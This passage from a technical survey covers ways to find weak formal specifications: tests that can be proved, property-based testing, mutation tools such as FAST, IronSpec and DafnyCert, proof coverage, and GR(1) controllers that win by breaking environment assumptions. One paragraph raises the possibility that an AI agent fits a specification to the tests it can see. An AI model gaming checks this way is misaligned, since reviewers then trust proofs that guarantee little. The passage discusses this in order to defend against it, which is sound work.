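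| Depth-first search | Explores each branch to its end | Proved theorems are not available to callers |
| Kruskal's algorithm | Connects all points of a network at least cost | Does not promise a tree that connects them, or least cost |
| Prim's algorithm | Same as Kruskal's | Accepts wrong outputs |
| Bellman-Ford | Finds shortest paths, even with negative lengths | Correctness depends on a true-or-false value computed at run time |

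The hash table stores its keys in an array of fixed size, so it can fill up. Its insert function returns true if it stored the key and false if it did not. The original specification required that a search can find the key after insert returns true, and that the table is unchanged after insert returns false. Both requirements are correct, but neither restricts when insert may return false, so a function that always returned false and stored nothing would have satisfied the specification.

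The agent's test created a table with three slots, inserted the key 0 and searched for it. The specification allowed insertion to fail even in an empty table, so the test needed a separate branch for failure, with nothing useful to prove there. The agent noted this in a comment as a weakness of the specification. After the repair, the test no longer needs the branch and proves that the insertion succeeds and the search finds the key. Swamy and Lahiri observe that reviewers easily miss gaps in how a function reports errors.

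Prim's algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects every point of a network with the lowest total weight. The test used a triangle with points 0, 1 and 2. The link between 0 and 1 has weight 1, the link between 1 and 2 has weight 2, and the link between 0 and 2 has weight 3. The correct tree leaves out the heaviest link, for a total weight of 3.

The agent could not prove that the function returns this answer. Although the postcondition was named `prim_correct`, it covered only the sizes of the output arrays and a few boundary values, such as a cost of zero for the starting point. It did not require the chosen links to connect the points, avoid loops or have the lowest cost. An implementation could therefore have joined point 2 directly to point 0, for a total of 4, and still satisfied it. The library did contain a theorem meant to show that the output was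 a minimum spanning tree, but its precondition was too strict to be useful. After the agents made several rounds of repairs, the test could prove that the tree contains exactly the two cheaper links.

The remaining 44 algorithms passed as precise enough. Swamy and Lahiri reviewed those tests and found them useful, but they warn that it would be hasty to trust the verdict, since small tests can miss parts of a specification. The eight gaps found among 52 algorithms are therefore a minimum, and they come from one unfinished library.

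Other researchers had already used provable tests to evaluate specifications, but writing the proofs for a whole library took too much work. Agents now do much of that work, although their proofs are often verbose. The tests could also come before anyone has proved the library correct. Swamy and Lahiri suggest this but warn that a specification settled so early may turn out to be impossible to prove.

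### Running the specification

Evaluating a specification on one pair takes much less work than proving something about it, if the specification can run. A condition on "every position in the list" can become a loop over the positions. The compiler that *Verus-SpecGym* uses makes this conversion only if the specification gives each variable lower and upper limits and the variable is a character or a fixed-size integer. A loop over every whole number would never finish. Ghost variables have no value when a program runs, so a condition that mentions them cannot run either.

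Random testing can still refute some unbounded conditions. One counterexample refutes "every whole number has this property", but refuting "some whole number has this property" requires ruling out every whole number, which no finite number of tests can do. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, solve this problem in many practical cases, because specifications usually ask for something that exists within a limited range, such as a position in a list. Their tool looks for the limit in the surrounding formula, proves that the limit holds, and then tries every value within it.

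Property-based testing generates random inputs and checks a stated property on each until one violates it. Programmers have used it on code since 2000. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, Feng and Sergey (2026) used it on specifications in Lean. They had first tried small proof-oriented tests, but Lean can prove fewer such statements automatically than Dafny can. A budget that covers dozens of these tests in Dafny covered three or four in Lean.

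For a test with input i and correct output o, they check three things:

- **Admissibility:** the precondition accepts i.
- **Soundness:** the postcondition accepts o.
- **Uniqueness:** the postcondition rejects every output other than o.

Feng and Sergey use the example of a sorting specification that requires the output to be in ascending order and each input value to appear as many times in the output as in the input. It doesn't forbid extra values, so the tester quickly finds that it accepts [0] as well as [] for the empty list. The formula as printed also skips the first element of the input, so it accepts [1, 2] as the sorted version of [3, 1, 2]. Feng and Sergey do not mention this second gap.

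Random outputs rarely expose faults in a specification, because wrong answers that satisfy it tend to resemble the right one. The tester therefore also makes small changes to the correct output, much as Lahiri's script does. In one problem, the program must write a number in binary with "db" at both ends, so that 0 becomes "db0db". The specification converts each character to a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so any character with a lower code also counts as 0, and the specification accepts "db/db". A random string would almost never start and end with "db", but changing one character of the correct answer exposes the fault.

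Feng and Sergey tested published reference specifications from two benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. They flagged 13 of 188 specifications in VERINA (7%) and 18 of 104 in CLEVER (17%), or about 10% overall. Only 104 of CLEVER's 161 problems converted cleanly into the form the tester needed, so the remaining specifications may contain further gaps.

Not all 31 cases are weak specifications. Feng and colleagues classify 16 of the 18 CLEVER cases as underspecified, one as a bug in the reference program, and one as a possibly incorrect specification. The CLEVER team acknowledged all 18, and the VERINA team corrected nearly all of its cases. The findings are therefore mostly genuine, though the post gives no count of discarded false alarms.

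A reader can easily miss such a gap, as one VERINA specification shows. The task is to find the last position of a number in a sorted list, or to return −1 if the number is absent. The specification has one clause for results of zero or more and another for −1, so it places no condition on −2. It also accepts position 0 when the list is empty and the number sought is 0, because Lean's lookup returns a default value of 0 for a position that doesn't exist. Requiring the result to be at least −1 and less than the length of the list fixes both faults.

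The tests found 13 of the 16 known faults in VERINA's specifications in nine minutes on a laptop. Feng and colleagues also had an AI prover compare the specifications with newly generated ones, which took about eight hours and helped find the other three. Both methods may have missed faults, so the share of all faults that testing finds is unknown.

### Gaps that small cases miss

VERINA's specifications had already passed tests of this kind. Ye and colleagues made at least three wrong cases from each correct one, unless the output could only be true or false, and confirmed that the specifications rejected them. The median problem had five correct cases and 12 wrong ones, and at least two authors reviewed each problem. The later audit used the same idea with more varied cases and still found gaps. In *Verus-SpecGym*, the first additional tests of a specification exposed many more failures,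 but later tests exposed fewer new ones as they began to repeat earlier tests.

The variety of test cases can matter more than their number. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote a routine for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme with several parameter sizes. The routine packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The prover found no possible run-time errors, and the routine passed the official tests for the smallest size. Only the tests for the larger sizes revealed the mistake, which more tests at the smallest size would not have caught.

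Tests can miss over-strict specifications in the same way. Feng and colleagues found three among their own generated specifications that were wrong only in edge cases. One of them imposed a limit on the output that should have applied only to the input. Every test case happened to satisfy the extra conditions, so no test failed.

Tests can be wrong too. Lahiri's tool reported that some "strong" specifications rejected correct outputs, but the mistake was in the expected answers, where someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. But small cases are easy to review, since anyone can check the cube of 5 without reading a formula.

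The uniqueness check also gives false alarms when a task has several right answers. Quicksort, for instance, begins by dividing a list into smaller and larger elements, and the order within each part doesn't matter. For such tasks, Feng and Sergey propose a weaker check, in which the user defines when two outputs are equivalent and the tester looks for two accepted outputs that are not equivalent. These tests also don't flag a specification that merely restates an algorithm. For example, "the output is whatever merge sort returns" would pass every sorting test.

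An agent that sees the tests may also fit the specification to them. The specification "if the input is [3, 1, 2], then the output is [1, 2, 3]" scores 1 for both soundness and completeness on any tests that use only that input, but it allows a program to do anything with any other list. Swamy and Lahiri have not seen agents do this, and the gaps they found were ordinary omissions. As a precaution, they suggest having separate agents write the tests and hiding the tests from the agents that write the specifications and proofs. *Verus-SpecGym* hides most of its tests, showing the agent only three cases that the specification should accept and none that it should reject.

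## Changing the program or the specification to see whether the proof notices

Ji and Xu describe a function that adds one to every element of a list. Its postcondition requires each element of the result to be one more than the element at the same position in the input. The function verifies, and it still verifies if someone adds a line that deletes the last element before the function returns, because the postcondition covers only positions that exist in the result. Given [0, 1, 2], the altered function returns [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 3]. The specification must also require the result to be as long as the input.

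Programmers call a slightly altered copy of a program a mutant. Mutation testing began in the 1970s as a way to judge test suites. If a tester changes a program slightly and every test still passes, the tests are probably missing something. The same method can be used to check a specification, with a verifier in place of the tests. A mutant is killed if it fails verification and survives if it passes.

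### Two directions

The auditor can also make the specification stricter without changing the program. If the add-one function still verifies after the auditor adds the clause about length, the program does more than the original specification required, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters.

Changing the program and tightening the specification find the same gaps in principle. Let S be the set of behaviours the specification allows. Suppose a mutant program satisfies the specification but returns y for some permitted input x where the original returns something else. Removing (x, y) from S then gives a stricter specification that the original program still satisfies. Conversely, suppose the original program satisfies a stricter specification that excludes some behaviour (x, y) in S. A program that returns y for x, and otherwise matches the original, then satisfies S but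 differs from the original.

In practice, tools try only small changes, but a small change to a program can correspond to a whole new clause in the specification. Changing the program and changing the specification also differ in what a tool can automate.

| | Changing the program | Changing the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mutants | Large, because programs are long | Smaller |
| Discarding pointless mutants | Hard, because no general procedure decides whether two programs behave alike | Often automatic, because a solver can check whether one condition implies another |
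| Judging whether a gap is intended | Existing tests can help | Existing tests don't help, because the program has not changed |

### Using tests to judge the survivors

Ji and Xu's tool, FAST, changes the program using 26 rules, such as replacing an operator, altering a constant or swapping the two branches of an "if". It then runs both the verifier and the project's tests on each mutant.

| Proof | Tests | Likely meaning |
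|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fail | The specification omits something that a test checks |
| Passes | Pass, and they cover the changed behaviour | The specification leaves this open on purpose |
| Passes | Pass, but they don't cover the changed behaviour | Undecided, so a person has to look |
| Fails | Pass | The tests may have a gap |
| Fails | Fail | Both catch the change, as they should |

A test that expects [1, 2, 3] for the input [0, 1, 2] would put the add-one mutant in the first row, even though whoever wrote it probably wasn't thinking about deleted elements.

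Ji and Xu first applied FAST to the Diem payment network, which has about 2,000 lines of core code in the language Move and five lines of specification for every seven lines of code. FAST found 404 places to make a change, few enough to try one random change at each, along with combinations of up to three. Sixteen mutants survived. Eight failed tests, four of them only after the project gained a new automated test set-up. Ji and Xu examined all 16 and confirmed 13 omissions, including five that the tests missed. The project has since fixed all 13.

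The most serious omission concerned a counter in each account that goes up by one after every transaction, which stops an attacker from resubmitting a transaction. One mutant added zero instead of one, and the proof still passed, though a unit test caught the change. A single added clause fixed this by requiring the new value to be the old value plus one.

The other three survivors were harmless. One replaced "greater than or equal to" with "greater than" in code that returns zero if an amount is at least as large as a balance, and otherwise returns the balance minus the amount. When the two are equal, both branches give zero, so the mutant behaves like the original. The remaining two changed a fee's price or quantity from zero to one. Only the product matters, and it stayed at zero.

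### Searching a larger program

Amazon's s2n is an implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. FAST found 6,772 places to change it. The tests finish in seconds, but the proof takes tens of minutes, so trying every change was not feasible. FAST instead uses an evolutionary search:

1. Start with a pool that contains only the original program.
2. Take the program with the highest score from the pool and change it, either at a new place or by replacing an earlier change.
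3. Run the verifier. If the proof passes, record a survivor and use the tests to judge it.
4. If the proof fails, compare the errors with those of the parent program. Keep the mutant if it removes some of the parent's errors without adding others, or if it triggers an error that the search has not seen before. Mutants with fewer errors and fewer changes score higher.
5. Raise the parent's score if the new mutant was worth keeping and lower it otherwise. Then return to step 2.

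FAST needed two attempts to produce one of the surviving mutants. An s2n function records facts about a connection as bits in a number, and uses the operator "or" to switch a bit on. FAST replaced "or" with "and", which can leave the number at zero. The specification forbids zero, so the proof failed, but the error was new, so FAST kept the mutant. It then tried "exclusive or", which switches the bit on if it is off, but switches it off if it is already on. This mutant passed both the proof and the tests.

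After 72 hours, FAST had found 348 survivors. Of these, 327 had a single change that worked on the first attempt, 12 took repeated attempts at one place, and 9 combined changes at several places. The evolutionary part of the search therefore contributed only 21 survivors, although Ji and Xu say mutants that needed several changes usually revealed more interesting gaps.

*Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) examines 22 of the surviving mutants, giving priority to those that failed tests. All 15 that had failed a test revealed real gaps. Of the seven that had passed, six changed code that no test covered, and these also revealed real gaps, bringing the total to 21. According to Ji, Amazon's developers acknowledged all the reports. Because the sample favoured mutants that failed tests, the 21 out of 22 can't be used to estimate how many of the other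 326 survivors reveal gaps.

One of the six untested changes was dangerous. Before a server reads the status of its certificate, s2n checks that the server has a certificate. FAST reversed this check, so the code tries to read the status only when there is no certificate, which crashes the program. s2n is supposed to guarantee memory safety, but neither the specification nor the tests constrained this check.

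The remaining mutant revealed an intended gap. It changed a constant from 2 to 3 in code that marks a connection as using a full handshake. The bit worth 2 means "full handshake" and the bit worth 1 means "negotiated", so the mutant turned on both. The specification explicitly allows "negotiated" to be on or off at this point. The tests covered the line and passed, so FAST correctly classified the gap as intended.

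The tests settled 10 of the 16 Diem cases and 16 of the 22 s2n cases, and people had to judge the rest. Ji reports that the tests cover 73% of Diem's code and almost 90% of s2n's. In a project with fewer tests, people would have to judge more cases.

### Checking and changing the specification

IronSpec, by Goldweber and colleagues, combines three methods for testing specifications in Dafny. The simplest is a sanity checker of about 300 lines, which reads a function's specification without running the verifier. It raises a high-severity flag if no postcondition depends on the input or none constrains the output. It raises a medium flag if the postconditions constrain only part of the output, and a low flag if they depend on only part of the input. The weak sorting specification gets a high flag because it never refers to the input list.

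Goldweber and colleagues applied IronSpec to six open-source verified systems. The sanity checker led them to five faults in three of these systems: a solver for logical formulas, a specification of the Ethereum blockchain, and Amazon's AWS Encryption SDK, a library for encrypting data. Only one fault had a high flag. The other four had medium flags, and each took less than an hour to confirm.

Two of the faults were in the encryption library's main functions, Encrypt and Decrypt. Both return a result with many fields, but their postconditions constrain only some of them. The inner functions have postconditions of their own, but the library does not export them, so a version of Encrypt that returns a zero byte as the ciphertext for every message would still verify, as would a Decrypt that returns a zero byte as the plaintext. The real implementations appeared to be correct, but the proofs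 did not show that they were.

IronSpec also creates mutants of the specification, for example by replacing "less than or equal to" with "less than". It changes one thing at a time and passes each mutant through three filters:

1. **Strength:** a solver checks whether the original specification implies the mutant. If it does, the mutant is no stricter than the original, so the proof would pass anyway and reveal nothing. For a precondition the test runs the other way, because accepting more inputs makes a specification stricter.
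2. **Vacuity:** IronSpec discards mutants that would make the specification hold trivially.
3. **Full proof:** the verifier checks the whole system again with the mutant in place of the original. If the proof passes, the mutant survives.

IronSpec then compares the survivors with one another and shows the developer only the strictest mutant in each related group.

For instance, replacing "less than or equal to" with "less than" in the weak sorting specification requires the output to be strictly ascending. This mutant is stricter than the original and not vacuous, so it reaches the third filter. A correct merge sort kills it, because it can return [1, 1, 2], which is not strictly ascending. A program that always returns the empty list does not kill it, and from this the developer learns that the program satisfies more than the specification requires.

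Mutation led to two of the ten confirmed faults, one in a distributed-validator protocol for Ethereum and the other in daisy-nfsd, a verified file server. In daisy-nfsd, surviving mutants showed that the specifications for reading a file's attributes and writing to a file would accept a server that always returns an error, much like the hash table whose insertion was always allowed to fail. The developers already knew of this fault and described it as subtle. Goldweber and colleagues, who were not experts in the system, found it in one to two hours. Small test proofs revealed the last three faults, in the consensus protocol QBFT.

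Goldweber and colleagues classify 13 of the 61 mutants that survived in all the experiments as false positives, because the gaps they revealed were intended. That is about a fifth, but the method was less precise on real systems. According to their detailed results, 36 of the 61 came from small examples with deliberate faults, and all 13 false positives were among the 25 from real systems. Of the other 12 from real systems, nine pointed to a real weakness and three concerned a part of the system's state that nothing else used. With so few survivors, though, a developer can easily check them all.

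### Survivors that change nothing

Changing the program produces far more survivors. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) collected 147 kinds of change from mutation tools for other languages and reduced them to 30 distinct ones that work in Dafny. To find changes that resemble real mistakes, they also read 1,475 commits that appeared to fix bugs in Dafny projects. These yielded ten more kinds of change, such as using the wrong variable, swapping two arguments or exchanging neighbouring statements.

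The resulting tool, MutDafny, generated 118,458 mutants of 794 programs, of which 30,459 survived. Many of these were in functions with no postcondition, where survival is unsurprising, but 11,035 were in functions that had one. Amaral and colleagues checked the 284 of those 11,035 that were in 24 randomly chosen files.

| Result of the manual check | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Revealed a weak specification | 77 |
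| Behaved exactly like the original program | 157 |
| Unclear | 50 |

The 77 useful mutants all came from five weak specifications. One, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the value, so a function that did nothing would have passed. Three others accepted an empty list as the answer, including one for finding the common elements of two lists. Other researchers had already reported at least three of the five.

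Checking the 284 mutants took one person eight hours. At that pace, all 11,035 would take about 310 hours. Amaral and colleagues suggest running the tool on each new part of a program as a developer writes it. This spreads out the work, but developers would still spend more than half their checking time on mutants that change nothing.

Ji and Xu had expected such mutants to be extremely rare, and found only one among the 16 survivors from Diem. MutDafny's broader range of changes may partly explain the difference. For example, swapping neighbouring statements often has no effect, and about 60% of the mutants made this way survived.

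A simple way to identify many of the useful survivors is to run them. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) generates up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition and runs the original program and each surviving mutant on them. If the outputs differ for an input, the specification allows both, since both programs satisfy it. The tool saves the mutant and the input as a certificate that anyone can recheck with Dafny.

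In one example, a function calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. If the ladder has a single rung at height 463 and the longest allowed step is 1, the answer is 462. The specification requires only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the entire function with "return 0", which verified even though it returns 0 instead of 462 for this ladder, showing that the specification was weak.

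DafnyCert can also certify that a specification allows only one output for each input. It writes a program that calls the function twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. The proof can use only the specification, not the function's code, so it succeeds only if the specification determines the output.

Of the specifications for 3,910 functions from two benchmarks, the tool automatically certified 3,055 as weak and 515 as strong. The other 340 took additional work, and 268 of them turned out to be weak and 72 strong. These proportions are for benchmark problems with self-contained functions, and specifications in industrial software may be quite different.

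Like Feng and Sergey's uniqueness check, DafnyCert flags specifications that rightly allow several answers, so a "weak" specification isn't necessarily wrong. The certificate shows that a survivor behaves differently, but somebody still has to decide whether the difference matters. FAST's use of tests could help with that decision.

### The cost of verifying mutants

Verifying mutants takes most of the time in these audits. MutDafny needed an average of 22 minutes per program. For QBFT, a single run of the full proof takes about an hour, and IronSpec needed between 80 and 162 minutes for each part of the specification it changed, even with a cluster of 21 servers. IronSpec's first two filters save time by discarding mutants before the slow third step.

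Silva and colleagues reduced the number of mutants needed by choosing better changes. They added nine kinds of change to MutDafny's 40, aimed at things that specifications often leave open, such as the contents or order of a list. On a sample of 491 functions, the full set found evidence of weakness in 404. A smaller set of 12 kinds found the same 404 with less than a quarter of the mutants. With a limit of five minutes per function, the smaller set found more weak specifications than the full one, 402 against 381, because it ran out of time less often.

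The crudest change, replacing the whole function with one that returns default values such as zero or an empty list, was also the most productive. It revealed 73% of the 404 weak specifications but accounted for only 0.6% of the mutants. An auditor with little time should probably try it first.

### Finding out what a proof used

Another way to save time is to look at the proof that already succeeded. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes a method Dafny can use to report which parts of the code and specification contributed to a proof.

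Dafny's solver proves that a program meets its specification by showing that a violation would contradict the code and the assumptions. Tomb and Joshi label each statement, assumption and goal. After a successful proof, the solver returns the labels it used to reach the contradiction, which are called an unsatisfiable core. The proof did not use any part of the program whose label is missing from the core.

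| Part missing from the core | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| A statement in the code | The specification doesn't constrain it, or the program never reaches it |
| An assumption or precondition | This proof does not need it |
| The goal itself | The proof succeeded vacuously, through a contradiction |

In one of their examples, a binary search has a precondition that the list is sorted but no postcondition, so Dafny proves only that the search never reads beyond the ends of the list. The core doesn't include the precondition, because the search stays inside the list whether or not it is sorted. The core also omits the statements that return the result, so the function could return any position and still pass verification.

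The method can also find vacuous proofs. In another example, a function is specified to return a position strictly between two given positions, and the program calls it with 0 and 1. No whole number lies between them, so the specification is contradictory, and Dafny then proves that an element of the list [42, 43] equals 45. The core does not contain this claim, and Dafny warns that its proof rests on contradictory assumptions.

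Tomb and Joshi tested the method on four collections of Dafny code, including the AWS Encryption SDK, and it produced between 38 and 301 warnings for each. Most concerned redundant assumptions or assertions, which are untidy but rarely dangerous. But 69 warnings in one collection came from a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny adds to every proof. The contradiction was the most significant mistake they found, and Dafny's developers have since fixed it.

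The analysis added between 20% and 73% to the total verification time, depending on the collection. A few difficult proofs accounted for most of the increase, and the median proof took at most 6% longer. The additional labels can also disturb the solver. Across the four collections, the number of failed proofs rose from 6 to 28, out of almost 23,000 goals.

An unsatisfiable core can be larger than necessary, so the method may count a statement as used when the proof doesn't need it. A bigger limitation is that a statement can contribute to a proof even if the specification constrains only part of the statement's effect. For example, every line of the add-one function contributes to its proof, so coverage would not indicate that the function could delete an element.

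Silva and colleagues compared DafnyCert with ProofPulse, a tool based on proof coverage. ProofPulse classified 393 of the 3,323 weak specifications as strong, compared with 21 for DafnyCert. But ProofPulse took about four hours of processing time and DafnyCert took 58, so coverage may be a sensible first check.

### Why counting dead mutants can mislead

Tools often report a mutation score, the share of mutants that the specification kills. The average score in MutDafny's experiment was 82%. A single survivor can reveal a serious gap even when the score is this high, and harmless survivors lower the score of a good specification.

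Silva and colleagues tested how reliable the score is on 324 functions that DafnyCert had failed to certify. They classified a specification as strong only if it killed every mutant. Of the 72 specifications that later turned out to be strong, 61 failed this test because some mutants behaved like the original. Another 21 specifications passed even though they were weak, because none of the mutants exploited their gaps. These functions were the hardest cases, so the score might be more reliable on ordinary ones.

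A proof can also fail on a mutant that the specification allows. To verify a loop, most automatic verifiers need a loop invariant, which must hold before and after each pass. Suppose the add-one function has an invariant that the list keeps its original length. A mutant that deletes an element inside the loop violates the invariant, so the proof fails. But the mutant may still satisfy the postcondition, which does not limit the length, and the proof might have succeeded with an updated invariant. In that case, the failed proof hides the postcondition's missing constraint on length.

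Ji reports that Diem's developers disagreed and regarded loop invariants as part of the specification, because the same conditions would become preconditions and postconditions if a programmer rewrote the loop as a recursive function. This is a reasonable view for someone maintaining the function. But a caller can rely only on the function's precondition and postcondition, so it can't use an invariant about length inside the loop to conclude that the result has the right length.

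### Gaps that small changes do not reach

FAST's rules alter existing code but never insert a new statement, so FAST would not have produced the add-one mutant that deletes an element. IronSpec is similarly limited because it can change the conditions in a specification, but a forgotten requirement may have no condition to change. In one experiment with a faulty sorting specification and a correct program, none of IronSpec's 50 mutants survived. Goldweber and colleagues attribute this to additional loop invariants in the program.

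Some gaps appear only when two changes are combined. A function in s2n first checks that a block of memory is valid and then fills it with zeros. The proof failed when FAST changed only the operator in the check, and it also failed when FAST only swapped the two branches that follow the check. With both changes, the proof passed, even though the function now ignored the result of the check. Trying all combinations soon becomes impractical, and it doesn't always help. Ji and Xu tried changes at every pair of places in Diem and found nothing new.

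More mutants would not reveal a mistake that the program and its specification share. Suppose the customer wanted the add-one function to leave numbers above 100 unchanged, but the developers forgot this in both the code and the postcondition. A mutant that correctly left those numbers unchanged would fail verification, and the tool would count it as killed.

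## Assumptions that are false or that the system can break

Many specifications have the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system achieves its goal". The assumption is usually necessary, since a robot can't carry parcels through a door that never opens. But an "if ... then" statement is also true when its "if" part is false, so a system that can make the assumption false can satisfy the specification without achieving its goal.

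### The robot in the doorway

The following example is an invented illustration. A robot has to deliver parcels through a door that opens again and again, but the door cannot open while the robot stands in the doorway. Let "opens" mean that the door opens at a given moment, "doorway" that the robot is standing in the doorway, and "delivers" that it delivers a parcel. In temporal logic, GF means "again and again, without end", and X means "at the next moment". The specification is

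(GF opens ∧ G(doorway → X ¬opens)) → GF delivers

If the robot parks in the doorway forever, the door can never open again, so the assumption GF opens is false. That makes the left side of the implication false and the whole formula true, even though the robot has stopped delivering parcels.

| Robot | Door | Do the assumptions hold? | Do deliveries continue? | Is the formula true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
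| Delivers when it can | Opens again and again | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waits beside the door for ever | Opens again and again | Yes | No | No |
| Waits beside the door for ever | Jams shut | No | No | Yes |
| Parks in the doorway | Cannot open | No | No | Yes |

The formula should excuse a robot whose door jams, but it also excuses a robot that blocks the door, which nobody intended. A check for contradictory assumptions does not detect this problem, because the assumptions are consistent as long as the robot stays out of the way.

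### Realizability and GR(1)

A robot that parks in the doorway is a particular danger in reactive synthesis, where a tool generates the controller from the specification. Klein's *Topics in Formal Synthesis and Modeling* (2011) describes a controller as a function that maps all the inputs so far to the next outputs. A specification is realizable if some controller satisfies it whatever the inputs are. The doorway specification is realizable, but both a controller that makes the robot do its job and one that parks it satisfy the specification, so a synthesis tool may return either.

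Synthesis tools treat the problem as a game. The environment chooses the inputs, the system chooses the outputs, and the system wins if the specification holds. Because this can take doubly exponential time for full temporal logic, many tools accept only a restricted class of specifications, Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1). A GR(1) specification has starting conditions, safety rules about what may happen from one step to the next, and goals that must recur for ever. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, write the condition on the recurring goals as

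(GF p₁ ∧ ... ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ ... ∧ GF qₙ)

where the p's are assumptions about the environment and the q's are guarantees by the system. The effort of solving such a game grows with the square of the number of states. That is low enough for practical use, and according to Klein, a bus controller for ARM chips was among the first real hardware blocks that anyone synthesized automatically from a temporal specification.

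The standard GR(1) algorithm already rules out some ways of cheating by requiring that the system never be the first to break a safety rule. Klein illustrates this with a controller that has one Boolean input and one Boolean output. The controller may assume that the input stays false after the first step and that the input and output agree infinitely often. It must copy the input to the output after the first step and make the output true infinitely often.

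A controller that always outputs true satisfies the plain implication. If the input stays false, input and output stop agreeing, and if the input becomes true, that breaks the assumption that it stays false. But the controller violates its own copying rule before the environment has violated any assumption. The standard algorithm does not allow this, so it reports that the specification is unrealizable.

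The parked robot breaks no safety rule, because its only duty is the recurring goal of delivering parcels. The standard algorithm therefore accepts it.

### Testing whether the system can break an assumption

Klein and Pnueli (2010), in *Revisiting Synthesis of GR(1) Specifications*, introduced the notion of a well-separated environment, which no system can force into a position where it cannot meet its own assumptions. Klein proves that, for these environments, the plain implication and the stricter version that the algorithm solves have the same solutions.

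The test for well-separation uses the ordinary GR(1) algorithm on a modified game:

1. Keep all the assumptions about the environment.
2. Remove the system's starting conditions and safety rules, so that it may do anything.
3. Replace the system's goals with GF false, which no run can satisfy.
4. Compute the states from which the system can win.
5. If the game can reach such a state, the environment is not well separated.

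Since the system cannot achieve an impossible goal, it can win only by making an assumption fail. The doorway robot wins this game from any position where it can reach the doorway.

Because the test removes the system's safety rules, it can warn about problems that a controller obeying those rules could not exploit. For example, it would still give a warning if the specification already forbade the robot to stop in the doorway. The test can also miss a problem. Klein notes that an environment with contradictory starting conditions may pass, because the game then has no starting state.

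In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) extended the test to show how the system can force a violation of the assumptions and to find a core, a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem. They applied the extended test to 79 specifications and concluded that the defect is "a common problem".

The guide to Spectra, a specification language and toolset from Tel Aviv University, includes a robot specification with five assumptions. One is that the robot is at a station again and again, and another is that its position relative to a station does not change while the motor is stopped. These two form a core, because the robot can make it impossible for both to hold by stopping its motor away from a station and never starting it again. The other three concern a cargo sensor and allow a faster violation. If the robot drops its cargo while backing up, one assumption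 requires the sensor to detect cargo at the next moment and another requires it not to.

People often discover the defect late. In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023) followed 20 students for a semester as they wrote 88 specifications in Spectra for robots and traffic lights. Six teams described problems with well-separation, and many students noticed them only after watching a controller run for some time. One team had a realizable specification whose controller met none of its guarantees.

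Another student team assumed that a robot's engine trouble would end at the moment the robot reached its starting point. But the environment moves before the robot in each step, so the environment's move cannot depend on where the robot goes in that step. The robot could therefore break the assumption by driving to the starting point. The team fixed this by letting the engine recover one step later.

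Cores and example strategies helped some of the students, but one team received a strategy with more than 150 states and could not follow it. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) presents faster ways to detect the defect, which may help with the long waits that students also complained about.

An auditor can also examine the finished controller. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) generated controllers for a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated warehouse robot and a quadcopter. Their tool searches each controller's states for deadlocks and for traps from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. Some specifications combined a fairness assumption about retrying failed actions with a memory of which actions still had to succeed. Even when realizable, these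 specifications could produce controllers that looped with no route to the goal. Conner and colleagues therefore recommend checking every controller before building it into a robot.

### Controllers that leave the environment a way to cooperate

The designer can sometimes repair the specification directly. In the doorway example, the assumption GF opens could become GF(opens ∨ doorway), meaning that the door opens again and again unless the robot is in the way. A robot parked in the doorway then satisfies the assumption, so it must deliver parcels, which it cannot do while parked. But to make this repair, the designer has to know how the robot could break the original assumption.

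Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, changed the synthesis algorithm instead. Their example is a maze with three columns and two rows, in which only the middle column connects the rows. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and the specification assumes that a moving obstacle in the same maze will keep visiting the other two.

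The synthesis tool slugs produced a robot that waits for the obstacle to move to the upper row, then drives to the lower left corner and stays there. The obstacle can never visit that corner again, so the assumption fails and the robot wins. If the obstacle delays at the start, the robot parks in the middle passage, with the same result.

Majumdar and colleagues require a controller to be non-conflicting, meaning that after any finite sequence of moves, the environment still has a way to satisfy its recurring assumptions. This condition concerns the choices that remain open, not any single run, so a designer cannot express it by adding another GR(1) formula and has to change the synthesis algorithm instead.

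The standard algorithm lets the system win either by progressing towards its goals or by staying forever in states where some assumption is unfulfilled. The new algorithm lets the system wait in such states only if the environment has a sequence of moves that ends the wait. In the maze, the robot now waits until the obstacle has reached the upper right corner, then drives up to its own corner, and the two continue to take turns in the passage forever.

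The number of symbolic steps still grows with the square of the number of states, but in practice the new algorithm is slower and produces larger controllers.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
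| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 second | 2,144 states, 4 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

All five controllers from the standard algorithm blocked the obstacle, so their small size is no advantage. Majumdar and colleagues also made blocking impossible by letting the obstacle jump over the robot. For the 3 × 20 maze, the standard algorithm then needed 3,926 states and 37 seconds, compared with 6,000 states and 163 seconds for the new algorithm. Much of the difference in size is therefore because parking takes fewer states than sharing a passage.

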